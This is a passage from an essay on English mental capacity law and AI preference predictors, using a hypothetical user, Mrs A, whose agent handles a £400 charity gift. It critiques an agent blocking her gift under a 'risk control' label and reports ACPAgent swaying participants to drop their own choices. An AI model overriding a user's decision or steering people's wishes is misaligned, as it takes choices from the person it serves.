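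He also held that "interests" include more than self-interest. Altruistic wishes can count, including ones the person would have formed if capable, and even if she never learns that anyone followed them. This is essential for Mrs A because a gift leaves the giver poorer. If only her own advantage counted, the decision-maker would have to stop the £20 as well.

The two standards diverge when something weighs against the likely wish. Suppose a capable Mrs A would have given the £400 and sat in a cold flat. Under substituted judgment the donation is made, but under best interests the cold also counts and may be decisive. Or suppose a capable Mrs A would have kept to £20, but the actual Mrs A is distressed every day that the animals are not getting more. That distress counts under section 4 as one of her present feelings, but not under substituted judgment, because the imaginary capable woman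 doesn't feel it.

*Wye Valley* also raises the question of which version of the person to imagine. Jackson thought it no more meaningful to think of Mr B without his illness and beliefs than to speak of "an unmusical Mozart". After half a century, the illness was part of who he was. Mrs A's disease came late, and there are decades of evidence about her without it, so it makes more sense to ask what she would have done before she became ill. The answer isn't conclusive, because she will live with the decision as someone who has Alzheimer's disease. If she lives with the disease for ten years, some attachments she forms in that time will be hers as well.

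### Refusals that bind and statements that count

Under sections 24 to 26, an adult with capacity can make an advance decision to refuse a specified treatment if she later lacks capacity to consent to it. If the decision is valid and applies to the treatment in question, it has the same effect as a refusal by a patient who has capacity at the time. Unlike other earlier wishes, it is not weighed in a best-interests assessment. She can express the decision in everyday language. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must also be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk.

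Her refusal of treatment can fail even if the form is in order. It is invalid if she withdrew it while capable, later gave an attorney power over the same treatment, or did anything else "clearly inconsistent" with it. It also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that she failed to anticipate circumstances that would have affected her decision. An AI system could find the document and check for a signature, but it is much harder to judge whether cheerful messages about a new grandchild are clearly inconsistent with refusing a ventilator. A doctor with doubts about this should take the question to a court.

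These sections cover only refusals of treatment. Mr B could not have used an advance decision to demand antibiotics, and Mrs A can't use one to guarantee the charity £400 or to limit her future self to £20. Whatever she writes about money is a statement under section 4(6)(a), which the decision-maker must consider but need not follow. A condition in a lasting power of attorney would come closest to a binding rule, because an attorney's authority is subject to any restrictions in the document.

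Suppose that three years ago, while she had capacity, a user set her agent never to let her donate more than £50 a month. As long as she has capacity for the decision, she can change the setting, so the limit doesn't bind her. Once she lacks that capacity, the setting becomes evidence of what she wanted, and fairly good evidence if she typed out her reasons. A box she ticked during installation would be much weaker evidence.

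### When a hospital calls the decision clinical

Section 4 would protect few people if a decision-maker could avoid it by calling the decision something else. Robert Barnor, 68, had a series of strokes from April 2025 and never regained consciousness. He depended on dialysis, and when his dialysis line failed in January 2026, his doctors decided against another long-term line. His family disagreed. The hospital trust replied that this was a clinical decision and that a court therefore had no best interests decision to make.

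Baker describes how the label for the decision changed. A doctor first wrote that further escalation of care would not be in Mr Barnor's "best interest". An outside specialist then advised the staff to check how they had recorded the decision, because disputes about clinical refusals and disputes about best interests go to different courts. The trust's solicitors later apologised for any confusion over the language.

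Theis refused to let Mr Barnor's daughter, Lesley Townsend, bring the case. The Court of Appeal overturned that refusal and held that any decision about the care and treatment of an adult who lacks capacity must be in the patient's best interests, with "no carve out" for clinical decisions. If the family and the doctors can't resolve a dispute about life-sustaining treatment, the responsible NHS body must apply to the court. The court still can't compel doctors to give treatment they consider clinically inappropriate, and Baker expected it to side with the doctors in many, perhaps most, such cases. Mr Barnor died on the morning of the next hearing.

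Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?* says the ruling has very significant implications for all medical decision-making about such adults. *Clinical decisions versus best interests*, by the trust's own solicitors, Capsticks, argues that the ruling appears to conflate clinical discretion with best interests and may send more disputes to court. 39 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal hands down judgment in landmark decision* points out that later cases will have to work out how the ruling fits with *N v ACCG* (2017), in which the Supreme Court held that the Court of Protection can choose only between available options. Barristers from those chambers also acted for the trust, but the question is fair, because it isn't obvious what the court is choosing between if the doctors will offer only one course.

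In *Townsend (Respondent) v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust (Appellant)* (2026), the UK Supreme Court is due to consider whether an NHS body must apply to the Court of Protection when the family wants a treatment that the doctors are not offering. The court gave the trust permission to appeal on 29 June 2026 and listed the hearing for 12 and 13 January 2027. Until it rules, the Court of Appeal's judgment stands.

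*Townsend* is about medicine, and extending it to software is an inference. Developers also label what their systems do, though. A bank that caps new monthly payments for every customer limits everyone's options. But if an agent blocks Mrs A's gift because she seems unable to decide, somebody has made a decision for her, and calling the block a "risk control" shouldn't take it outside section 4.

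### The disability convention and the Law Commission's proposal

Some critics think section 4 is the wrong test altogether. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities states that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires measures relating to the exercise of that capacity to respect the person's rights, will and preferences. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention went further and called for the "best interpretation of will and preferences" to replace best interests for adults. The UK ratified the convention in 2009 but has not made it part of domestic law.

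On that view, Munby's list is flawed because it lets a judge consider a wish carefully and then reject it as unwise, which nobody may do to a person who has capacity. Jackson partly met this criticism. To protect the rights of people with disabilities, he refused to discount Mr B's wishes automatically, and Series (2016), in *The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions*, notes that he gave them significant weight. According to The Small Places (2014), a blog on this area of law, the *Sykes* judgment came as close to the convention's approach as existing law allows.

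A common reply is that will and preferences can conflict. Mrs A wants £400 to go to the animals and presumably also wants to be warm in January. Anyone looking for the best interpretation of her will and preferences still has to weigh these wishes and decide which matters more to her. But this weighing is narrower, because it considers only her own priorities. The convention also requires safeguards against undue influence, so it does not oblige anyone to pay whatever sum a persuasive caller has talked her into giving.

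The Law Commission tried to move the Act in this direction in 2015, suggesting that decision-makers should assume the person's wishes determine her best interests unless there is good reason to depart from them. Jackson replied in his judgment on Mr B that this would only start a debate about what counts as a good reason, and that applying the Act properly was enough. Other opponents said that following the person's wishes would often be unrealistic, and that past and present wishes may conflict or be unclear. But most respondents to the consultation agreed with the proposal. The Commission answered that a debate about good reasons would be better than the existing one about whether to give wishes any weight at all. 5 Stone Buildings say the judges' appeal to the existing Act begs the question, because judges had disagreed in *Aintree v James* about how to apply it.

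The final proposal, in 2017, was milder. Decision-makers would have to find out the person's wishes so far as reasonably practicable and give them "particular weight". Professionals would have to explain any decision not to follow those wishes. Parliament has not adopted the proposal, and section 4(6) still had its 2005 wording when Baker quoted it in March 2026.

The proposed duty to give wishes particular weight might not have helped Mrs A, who gave £20 for decades and now insists on £400. The Commission thought that if past and present wishes were inconsistent, it would not be reasonably practicable to ascertain them, so the duty would not arise. The duty to explain would have been more useful to her. An AI proxy's designers could build it in without waiting for Parliament, by having the system record what she asked for and requiring the human decision-maker to write down why the decision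 was different.

### Twenty pounds for thirty years, then four hundred

Suppose that Mrs A has given a charity £20 a month for thirty years. Her payments are good evidence that she cares about the charity, but weaker evidence that she wants to give £20 and no more, because people set up a standing order and forget it. Prices have roughly doubled in that time, so she would need to give about £40 now to match the value of her first donation. A letter in which she considered giving more and decided against it would be far better evidence of how much she wants to give than 360 identical payments.

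Mrs A now wants £400 to go to the charity, and the decision-maker needs to know why. According to Wills & Trusts Law Reports' *ADS v DSM & ors* (2017), a court considering a woman's statements about her will had to take into account factors including her capacity when she made them, whether they had a sound factual basis, and whether anyone had influenced her inappropriately. If Mrs A believes that the charity will return the money at Christmas, she wants to lend it, and her insistence is poor evidence that she wants to give it away. Giving her wish less weight for that reason is different from the automatic discount that Jackson rejected.

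An agent's records could help show how strong and consistent the wish is, if someone reads them with care. Perhaps she asked for the larger gift on twelve days in a month, but on eleven of those days an appeal from the charity had arrived in the morning. Her requests may then have been responses to the appeals rather than evidence of a settled wish.

In an article summarised by 5 Stone Buildings, Ruck Keene, Cooper and Hobbs suggest several ways to handle a clash between past and present wishes. One is to treat people who will regain capacity differently from those who won't. Another is to give less weight to earlier wishes about a situation that the person had never experienced. Their most radical idea is that in a true clash the decision-maker should proceed as if the person had no ascertainable wishes. For Mrs A this would discard too much, because her past and present wishes conflict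 about the amount but agree about the cause. Neither a person nor a model should average £20 and £400, because she has never asked for £210.

Paragraphs (b) and (c) then add what Mrs A would have valued and considered if she had capacity. She would surely have looked at her bills. If they come to £800 a month, the larger gift leaves her £300 to spare. If her wish is also steady, her own and consistent with what she has written, there is a strong case for whoever now decides for her to send the whole £400, as she wanted, even though she lacks the capacity to make that decision herself.

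If the bills come to £1,050, the gift would leave her £50 a month, and a £600 boiler repair would use up a year of that. Mrs A might have accepted this if she still had capacity, but most people who love animals would not. A gift of £100 would then be easier to defend, because it is five times what she gave before and would leave her £350 a month.

An attorney would face a separate limit, because section 12 allows gifts from the person's money only in certain cases. A gift to a charity she already supports qualifies if its value is not unreasonable in all the circumstances, particularly the size of her estate. If she has no savings, giving £4,800 a year from a pension of £18,000 may well be too much. The attorney would then need the Court of Protection's authorisation, even if sure that she wanted to make the gift.

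The decision-maker should expect to revisit the sum, whatever it is. Mr B's refusal protected him only as long as he maintained it. If by spring Mrs A has stopped mentioning the animals and worries every day about the gas bill, her present wishes have changed, and section 4(6) applies to the new ones too.

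## Predicting a person's wishes from their data

Whoever decides about Mrs A's gift has to infer what she would value and consider if she still had capacity. The evidence may be in fifteen years of email, which is more than a daughter or a deputy is likely to read. A preference predictor is a statistical or language model that uses such data to estimate what a person would choose. Researchers have developed the idea almost entirely for medical treatment, usually for patients who can't speak for themselves and left no instructions. Their work doesn't deal with the Mental Capacity Act or with gifts, so applying it to Mrs A is an inference.

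### From a survey to a model of one person

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler made the first formal proposal for predicting patients' treatment wishes from their data. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes how it would work. Researchers would ask a large sample of people about their age, religion, education, health, attitudes and experience of illness, and what treatment they would want in various hypothetical situations. They would then fit a statistical model to predict the answers from the characteristics. When a patient lost capacity, staff would enter her characteristics and get the probability that she would want a given treatment. Rid and Wendler suggested three uses for this figure: as an aid to discussion, as a weak default that stands unless the family or other surrogate objects, or as a strong default that can be overridden only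 for compelling reasons.

A model of this kind cannot identify people whose wishes differ from those of most people with the same characteristics in its data. Suppose that 70% of people with Mrs A's characteristics would refuse a treatment. The model predicts refusal for all of them, so it is wrong about the other 30%.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed using the person's own data instead. Their predictor, which they call the P4, would be a fine-tuned language model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small, specialised body of text, so that it keeps its general command of language but its output shifts towards the patterns in that text. The text could include:

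- the person's emails, blog posts and social media posts, and records of her past treatment decisions
- answers she gave, while capable, to questions about hypothetical treatments
- her choices in experiments that make her trade one thing for another
- what people close to her say she would want, probably collected after she has lost capacity.

Developers could also combine the two approaches by starting from a model trained on population surveys. They could give medical records more influence than shopping history by repeating the records more often during training.

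The P4 would estimate which treatment a person would want, how they would want others to decide for them, and how strong and certain those preferences are. Earp and colleagues give the example of S, a 26-year-old with a severe brain injury whose husband and parents disagree about whether to keep feeding her artificially. A survey might show that most young women like her would refuse the feeding, while her own writing might suggest she would want it to continue.

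### Testing the prediction

Nobody can check such a prediction directly, because the person can no longer give a capable answer. If doctors withhold treatment, she may die, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accept that no method can fully overcome this problem. Researchers usually ask capable people what they would want in hypothetical situations instead, then measure how often relatives and the model predict their answers. Researchers could also study people close to losing capacity, giving the model only earlier data and comparing its predictions with what each person says shortly before the loss and, if possible, after recovery.

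Predictions about money can be tested against choices the person actually made. A developer could hide the gifts Mrs A made in her last five years with capacity and have the model predict them from everything earlier. But if she gave £20 every month, a model that always predicted £20 would score perfectly without learning anything about whether she would ever give £400.

Relatives and other surrogates, the human baseline for these predictions, misjudge what a person would want in about a third of hypothetical cases, according to a systematic review that Funer and Hempeler cite. Earp and colleagues write in their 2024 proposal that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is clinically indicated. Both findings can be true because easier cases raise the average accuracy.

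The models tested so far do about as well as relatives, or somewhat better:

| Choice to predict | What the model had | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to accept resuscitation (1,811 Swiss survey participants) | survey data, in three versions of increasing detail | up to 70.6% |
| Which of two cancer treatments to have (50 synthetic patients) | 28 other choices by the same patient | 70.5% and 69.9% |
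| Which of two kidneys to accept (605 synthetic patients) | one other choice by the same patient | 75.5% |
| The same | three other choices | 78.2% |
| The same | five other choices | 80.0% |

The Swiss result comes from *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), the first proof of concept for a predictor built with machine learning. All three versions, including one that used only demographic data, predicted participants' wishes more accurately than their partners did. Earp and colleagues (2026) note that its developers included Starke and Jox, who had earlier doubted that a P4 was technically feasible. How much the model adds depends on how evenly the participants were divided. If 65% of them wanted resuscitation, answering "yes" every time would be right 65% of the time.

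Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues used GPT-4, now an old model, in both studies of synthetic patients. In the cancer study, *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, they derived the patients from real people's answers. Given only five earlier choices, GPT-4 was right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The kidney study, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, reports much better results, but four extra choices improved accuracy by only 4.5 points, so most of GPT-4's success there may have come from preferences that nearly all patients share. Its simulated patients also came from a statistical model of choice and are probably more consistent than real people.

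The 2026 paper by Earp and colleagues cites a higher figure from a study by Park and colleagues, in which a language model given a person's interview predicted a wide range of their attitudes and preferences with about 85% accuracy. That 85% is relative to how well people reproduced their own survey answers two weeks later. The model's raw accuracy on those answers was about 69%.

So 70% is a reasonable figure, at least for choices between two options. Suppose the only question is whether Mrs A would have wanted to give more, her daughter is right 68% of the time, a predictor is right 70% of the time, and nothing else is known. If their errors are independent, they are right about 83% of the time when they agree. When they disagree, the predictor is right about 52% of the time, which is barely better than chance. In practice their errors probably overlap, because both draw on the same life,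 and they would then be right less than 83% of the time when they agree.

### Fifteen people and an agent they had just trained

People might trust a predictor more if they had trained it while they still had capacity. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*) tried this in Singapore with ACPAgent, a prototype that recommends whether its user should receive cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Fifteen people aged 40 or over took part in four workshops. Each participant first told the system which activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life.

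They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each, the participant decided whether to have CPR, saw ACPAgent's recommendation and reasoning, and said whether they agreed. The "training" added the participant's answers to the next prompt and did not change the underlying model.

The participants agreed with ACPAgent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. But in 9 of the 65 they had first chosen the opposite and accepted the recommendation after reading the reasons. ACPAgent matched the participant's own prior choice in 56 of 75 cases, about 75%. Giving everyone the majority's answer to each scenario would have matched 53, though this rule has an advantage because it is built from the participants' own answers. These figures give little sign that the personal information helped.

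ACPAgent contradicted participants 19 times, and in 9 of those cases the participant came to agree with it. Sim and colleagues recognise that the agent had influenced these participants. Perhaps its reasons helped some of them see what they really wanted. One participant said that it "give[s] me words that describe what I'm feeling". Another complained that it was "very agreeable" and should have been more critical. An agent that puts vague feelings into words can also change them, and the agreement rate can't distinguish between the two effects.

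All the participants were capable adults who could reject a recommendation, and they did so 10 times. A person who has lost capacity may be unable to do that. The study shows that people can use such a system and often accept its advice, but not that it would represent their wishes accurately ten years later. Sim and colleagues also caution that single sessions with clear, simplified scenarios may have influenced the answers, and that presenting the agent as personalised may have increased trust.

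An English decision-maker would probably find the participant's own answers the most useful part of such a session, for example a dated note in which Mrs A explained, while she still had capacity, what she would give up for the animals. Ideally, the record would include the answer she gave before she saw the system's recommendation, along with any later change.

### What models do with stated values

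A model that has the right information about a person may still make little use of it. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested this with two case descriptions drawn from American health records, one about cancer and one about chest discomfort. Basu paired each description with either one of twelve statements by the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life, or a note that the patient had stated no preference. Four models each received all 26 combinations, for a total of 104 trials. In each trial, the model recommended a course of action and rated it from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

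| | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating with no stated preference | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Average change after a statement, in points | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Changes in the expected direction | 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 100% |

Every model acknowledged the patient's values in every trial that included a statement of them, but the ratings changed only modestly, by 0.5 to 1.1 points on a scale with a range of 4. That is 13% to 27% of the maximum possible change, which agrees with Basu's own index, so the 3% to 7% he reports must be a slip. It is also unclear how much the ratings should have changed. A patient with chest discomfort may need much the same tests whatever he thinks about longevity.

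The first row is more worrying because, with no preference stated, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations 1.5 points higher than Claude and Gemini rated theirs. That gap is larger than any model's average shift in response to the patient's stated preferences, so the choice of model could affect the advice more than the patient's values do. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from two cases, run once each and scored by the models themselves. Basu also tried six changes to the prompt on GPT-5.2. Telling it to list the patient's values first did not make it more responsive, and none of the six changes produced a statistically significant improvement.

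If a model writes that it has "taken into account Mrs A's lifelong love of animals", that sentence is no evidence that her love of animals affected the gift it recommends. To check this, someone can run the same request without the letter about animals, and again with a letter saying that she wants to leave her savings to her daughter. If the model recommends £60 each time, it isn't using her values to set the amount.

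### When the evidence exists and when it doesn't

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that better accuracy would not make the personalised predictor (P4) useful. If a person's data contains evidence of what she wanted, the people deciding can examine that evidence themselves. If it doesn't, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training, which is the population-based guessing that the P4 was supposed to replace. That guess may still sound like her, and a distressed family can't easily tell it is one.

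Fine-tuning also discards context, leaving no reliable trace of who heard a remark, when the person made it or whether she was joking. Marchegiani would rather use a language model to search the person's data and quote the relevant passages, with their dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. Relatives and clinicians would then weigh the passages.

Her argument is convincing when there is one clear statement, but less so when the evidence is many small clues. Mrs A may never have written about a large monthly gift, but two hundred messages might show that she settled her bills before giving anything away and disliked being pressed by fundraisers. Marchegiani could reply that the search should find those messages, since they are evidence too. But somebody still has to combine them, and a model might do this better than a tired relative. A search tool also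 makes choices about which passages are relevant and which side each one supports.

A reasonable compromise would be to let a model give an estimate only with the passages that support it. This is hard with fine-tuning because, as Marchegiani explains, fine-tuning diffuses the data through the model, and nobody can reliably trace an answer back to it. It is easier if the person's messages are in the prompt. Basu's results are a reason to check whether removing the cited passages changes the estimate.

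### A prediction is not an act of will

Funer and Hempeler raise an objection that would apply even to a perfect predictor. Someone who writes an advance directive makes a choice and authorises others to act on it, whereas a prediction is only evidence of what she might have chosen. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who called advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". Funer and Hempeler therefore rank what the person has expressed above what others presume, and want developers to put at least as much effort into helping people plan while they can as into building predictors. They accept that predictors may be useful when the person has left no such guidance.

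In English law, a valid advance decision to refuse treatment binds doctors, but a prediction that the person would refuse doesn't, even if it is 99% accurate. The contrast is weaker for money, because Mrs A's written instructions wouldn't bind anyone either, though unlike a prediction they would come from her.

Supporters of the P4 agree that respecting autonomy takes more than satisfying preferences. They also welcome other scholars' suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive for the person to correct and approve while she has capacity. Her approval would supply the act of will. The ACPAgent study is a reason to be careful with such drafts, since people may approve a well-written answer that they would not have given themselves. It would be safer to ask for her answer before showing her the draft.

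People may also have views on whether their wishes should be predicted at all. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, report a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% would want a predictor to contribute to decisions if an accident left them incapacitated, and 15.2% would not. If Mrs A is among the 15.2%, it would be strange for her agent to claim to respect her wishes while using a predictor. The agent should ask her now whether she wants one used, while she can probably still answer.

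### What the records leave out

Refolo and colleagues reviewed 16 publications and found that bias was a recurring objection. Ahmad's *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) explains why bias is hard to correct. Medical records reflect the institution's point of view and often document the preferences of marginalised patients poorly. In the United States, Black patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, and a model trained on such records could treat race as a sign of what a patient wants. Forcing recommendation rates to be equal across racial groups could also be wrong, because the difference may come partly from mistrust or poor communication and partly from real differences in values.

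A model trained on one person's data avoids some of this, but personal archives have gaps too. People write to companies when something goes wrong and rarely mention a standing order that works. Mrs A's inbox may contain forty emails about a faulty boiler and none about the charity, so a model would learn more about how she deals with the gas company than about her generosity.

Mrs A's agent answers her messages, so some of the text sent in her name is not hers. Developers who train a predictor on her outgoing mail may therefore be training it partly on the agent's style and assumptions. The agent should label every message it drafts from the first day, because its messages will be very hard to separate from hers later.

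### The case for personalising anyway

In a 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues answer all the published criticism they knew of, including fifteen commentaries in one journal. The paper appeared a month before Marchegiani's article, so it doesn't address her version of the dilemma. Their main argument is that no method can establish with certainty what an incapacitated person would have wanted, so the available methods should be tested against one another and the best approximation used. They point out that people, like language models, are sensitive to the wording of a question. They admit that no detailed prototype of their own design exists yet and that only experiments will settle how well it works.

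This comparison is a fair answer to critics who demand certainty from a machine but accept guesses from a spouse. It leaves open how accurate a predictor must be before anyone should rely on it. It also helps little with gifts, because the evidence covers choices between two treatments, while Mrs A could give any sum from nothing to £1,500. Under the Act, an English decision-maker must consider much more than what the person would probably choose, so even a predictor that guesses Mrs A's choice better than her daughter does would cover only part of the decision.

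### Mrs A's old emails and her present insistence

That part falls under paragraphs (b) and (c) of section 4(6), which cover what she would have valued and considered. Suppose the archive contains two relevant emails. In 2012 she told her sister that the cats' home would get everything if the children forgot another birthday. In 2017 she turned down an appeal for an extra £50 because she had to replace the boiler.

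The first message may well be a joke, and a decision-maker who reads it in full can probably tell. The second records a real decision. It suggests that Mrs A, if she had capacity, would ask whether a large bill was coming before she gave more, which is the kind of factor the Act refers to. A predictor might use this and similar messages to estimate that she would have given about £60. The decision-maker can consider that estimate, but it isn't one of her wishes. The pattern behind it is more useful because someone can check whether the boiler is due for replacement.

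A predictor built on her emails up to 2020 contains no information about her present feelings. She has repeatedly asked for the £400 and is upset when the agent mentions £20, but the predictor would return the same £60 if she stopped asking tomorrow or asked for £800. Ahmad calls treating outdated values as current ones the "frozen self" error. Earp and colleagues also accept that what an incapacitated patient wants now may deserve consideration in its own right.

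Adding her recent messages to the training data would not solve this, because it would mix what she wanted before the disease with what she wants now, and the result would estimate neither. It would be better for developers to end the predictor's data at a date before anyone doubted her capacity, and keep a separate record of what she says today. Alzheimer's disease develops slowly, so any date will be partly arbitrary, and the decision-maker should know which one the developers chose.

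The decision-maker could also read the 2017 email to Mrs A. She may say that she had forgotten the boiler and that £400 is too much, or that she has a new boiler now and the animals still need the money.

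## Consulting carers, family and attorneys

Mrs A may not remember whether anyone replaced the boiler, but her daughter might. Section 4(7) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires the decision-maker to take into account the views of certain people, if it is "practicable and appropriate to consult them":

- anyone the person has named as someone to consult on the matter, or on matters of that kind
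- anyone who cares for her or is interested in her welfare
- any attorney she has appointed
- any deputy.

The Code of Practice from the Department for Constitutional Affairs tells the decision-maker to ask carers, family and attorneys what they think is in the person's best interests, and what they know about her wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. Asking the daughter "What has she told you about giving money away?" is therefore much better than asking "Would you let her send £400?", which invites the daughter to give her own preference.

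The duty to consult arises only once Mrs A can't make the decision herself. Until then, an agent should get Mrs A's permission before asking her daughter about the gift.

### A phone call at three in the morning

The leading case on what is practicable concerns Carl Winspear, who was 28 and had cerebral palsy and epilepsy. He went into a Sunderland hospital with a chest infection on 2 January 2011. His mother, Elaine, stayed until about nine in the evening and rang the ward at ten. At about three in the morning, a registrar put a notice on Carl's record telling staff not to attempt resuscitation if his heart stopped, and added "Speak to family in the morning". The registrar believed that resuscitation could not work because Carl's spine was severely curved, and he didn't expect Carl to get worse overnight. When a consultant discussed the notice with Ms Winspear later that morning, she objected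 strongly and the hospital cancelled it. Carl died of pneumonia that evening.

The notice had stood for about nine and a half hours, and Ms Winspear's claim did not challenge the medical judgment behind it. The judge, Blake, still held that the hospital had breached section 4(7) and Carl's right to respect for his private life. *Elaine Winspear v City Hospitals Sunderland NHS Foundation Trust* (39 Essex Chambers, 2015) quotes him as saying that a clinical judgment is a necessary first step before such a notice but "not generally a sufficient one". In *Winspear*, a note for hospital staff, Wheeler (2016) explains that consultation was appropriate and practicable because Ms Winspear had cared for Carl all his life, had come in with him and had kept in touch, and the registrar could have telephoned her at three. Her solicitors, Leigh Day, report in *High Court rules doctors should consult on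 DNR orders for disabled patients* that she also argued the registrar could have put off the decision until they could meet.

Because it had failed to consult, the hospital lost its defence under section 5, which normally protects carers from liability. 39 Essex Chambers conclude that decision-makers must actively consult, and can't merely take account of views they happen to have heard. Mental Health Law Online's *Winspear v City Hospitals Sunderland NHSFT* (2015) reports that the judge thought a declaration was enough and awarded no damages.

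Neither this case nor the next involved software, so applying them to an agent is an inference. An agent can send a message at any hour, so its user would find it hard to argue that contact was impracticable. But an unread message is not consultation. The payment is not due for nine days, so the decision-maker can wait for Mrs A's daughter to reply. An agent that blocks or sends the £400 and then notifies the family has, like the registrar, acted before consulting them.

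### An attorney whom nobody asked

In the second case, the patient, RW, was 72 and had advanced dementia, a brain injury and no family. In 2020 he had appointed a solicitor, Meinir Evans, as his attorney for money and health. He went into hospital on 24 December 2025 after a seizure, and by 29 December the staff had recorded that he had an attorney they should contact. On 6 January they tried to feed him through a tube in his nose. He pulled it out, and on 8 January they decided not to put it back and moved to comfort care.

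In *Cwm Taf Morgannwg University Health Board v RW & Anor*, Theis (2026) found that the hospital had not contacted Ms Evans until she went to the ward herself on 13 January. She had rung on 2 January and heard that RW was doing better. By her account, staff were reluctant during the visit to accept that she was his attorney. She applied to the court the day after her visit. She was included in a meeting on 19 January that produced an agreed plan. RW went back to his care home on 23 January and died there four days later.

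The health board accepted that it had acted unlawfully. Theis held that the board had a duty to contact Ms Evans for her views and any knowledge of RW's wishes. Theis also ordered the board to pay Ms Evans's costs, although courts generally make no order about costs in welfare cases. She did not decide whether earlier consultation would have changed what happened to RW, and the coroner was investigating his death. Ms Evans's barrister argued that the hospital would have learned from a conversation that RW needed a slow, patient approach to eating, which his care home knew how to provide.

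39 Essex Chambers say that failures to apply the Act are not uncommon, but that it was uncommon for the attorney to be a very experienced solicitor, as here. One of their editors represented Ms Evans and took no part in that comment. Kitzinger (2026), in *Consultation with Health and Welfare Attorneys/Deputies*, describes an earlier London case in which the attorneys were the patient's son and daughter. The patient had written on the form appointing them that they must "fight to help me live", but the hospital did not consult them about withdrawing life-sustaining treatment. An independent expert later recommended restarting her tube feeding, and she died before the final hearing.

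Kitzinger, who watched one of the RW hearings and is her own sister's deputy, also distinguishes informing people from consulting them. Her sister's doctors held meetings to tell the family about their goals, but did not ask what her sister would have wanted. An agent that notifies the daughter of every large payment likewise informs her without consulting her.

Searching RW's records would not have replaced a call to Ms Evans either. She disputed a care home note from June 2025 that looks like valuable evidence of his wishes under section 4(6). The note recorded that, when he could still communicate, he had said that he did not want resuscitation and wished to die peacefully. Ms Evans said he could not have expressed such thoughts by then, and that the home had confirmed writing the note itself for an annual review. A doctor's statement to the court quoted the note without its last sentence,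 which was about contacting RW's solicitor. A language model that searched the file for RW's wishes would very likely have found the note and quoted it too, but somebody had to ask the home to learn how the note came to be written.

Someone with a right to be consulted may not know much about the person's wishes. According to Kitzinger, the health board's barrister told the court that Ms Evans recalled RW asking her to "fight for him" but couldn't say what he had meant, and that her records were in storage. Kitzinger, by contrast, collected eight letters about her own sister's wishes from her sister's partner, family and friends after a car crash left her sister with severe brain injuries in 2009. Mrs A's agent could help her by inviting people she chooses to write down what they know of her wishes now, while she can still correct them.

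### Advocates for people with nobody to consult

The Act created independent mental capacity advocates for people who have only paid carers to speak for them. An NHS body must instruct one before it provides serious medical treatment, and an NHS body or local authority must do so before it arranges a hospital stay of more than 28 days or a care home stay of more than eight weeks. Both duties have exceptions for urgent cases. The advocate may interview the person in private and copy relevant health and care records. The role can also include working out what the person would probably want, finding alternatives and getting another medical opinion. The decision-maker must take the advocate's submissions into account.

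The duty to instruct an advocate doesn't apply if the person has an attorney with authority over the decision. So the hospital did not have to instruct an advocate for RW, although his attorney apparently knew little about his wishes and RW had no lawyer of his own at either hearing.

Gifts are not on the list either, so nobody has to instruct an advocate for Mrs A. But under the Code an advocate may act in adult protection cases even if family or friends are involved, which could apply if someone suspected a caller of exploiting her. An AI system might help the advocate sort through records. It should be a different system from the one working for the decision-maker, because whoever arranges for advocates under the Act must have regard to the principle that the person's representative should be independent of anyone responsible for the decision.

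### Whom to contact and what to reveal

An agent could easily consult the wrong people. If it ranks Mrs A's contacts by number of messages, the charity's fundraising department and the gas company may come first. It would do better to ask her now whom she wants consulted, and about what, since she may trust her daughter with her health but not with her bank statements. If someone claims to be her attorney, the agent should have the registered document checked straight away. Kitzinger notes that staff can view a registered power online with an access code, which might have saved Ms Evans much of a day.

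The Code requires decision-makers to balance consultation and confidentiality. They should discuss confidential information only with people whom it is appropriate to consult and whose views are relevant to the decision. Even a request for someone's views can disclose confidential information. Anyone who receives a message beginning "Because Mrs A can no longer decide about her donations" learns that she lacks capacity.

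The agent can therefore start by asking about the past, without mentioning any figures. The daughter will eventually need to know about the £400 and the bills to judge whether her mother could live on the rest. The friend at the charity can describe what Mrs A has said about animals without learning what her pension is. It would also be wise for a human to approve each disclosure, because nobody can take it back.

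### When the daughter's own agent replies

If the daughter also has an agent, it might answer within four seconds that her mother "would not want this". That may be the daughter's own view or the software's prediction of it. Section 4(7) concerns people's views, and a prediction of someone's view is weaker evidence than the view itself. Suppose the daughter is right about her mother's wishes two times in three, and her agent is right about the daughter's view four times in five. If their errors are independent, the agent's answer is right only 60% of the time (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3).

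Rejecting every reply that software helped to write would be unreasonable, because some people can't easily write without it. People already accept a letter that a solicitor drafted if the client has read it and agrees. The daughter should adopt the reply as her own, and the decision-maker should then ask her something it didn't cover, preferably in a phone call that the two agents can schedule.

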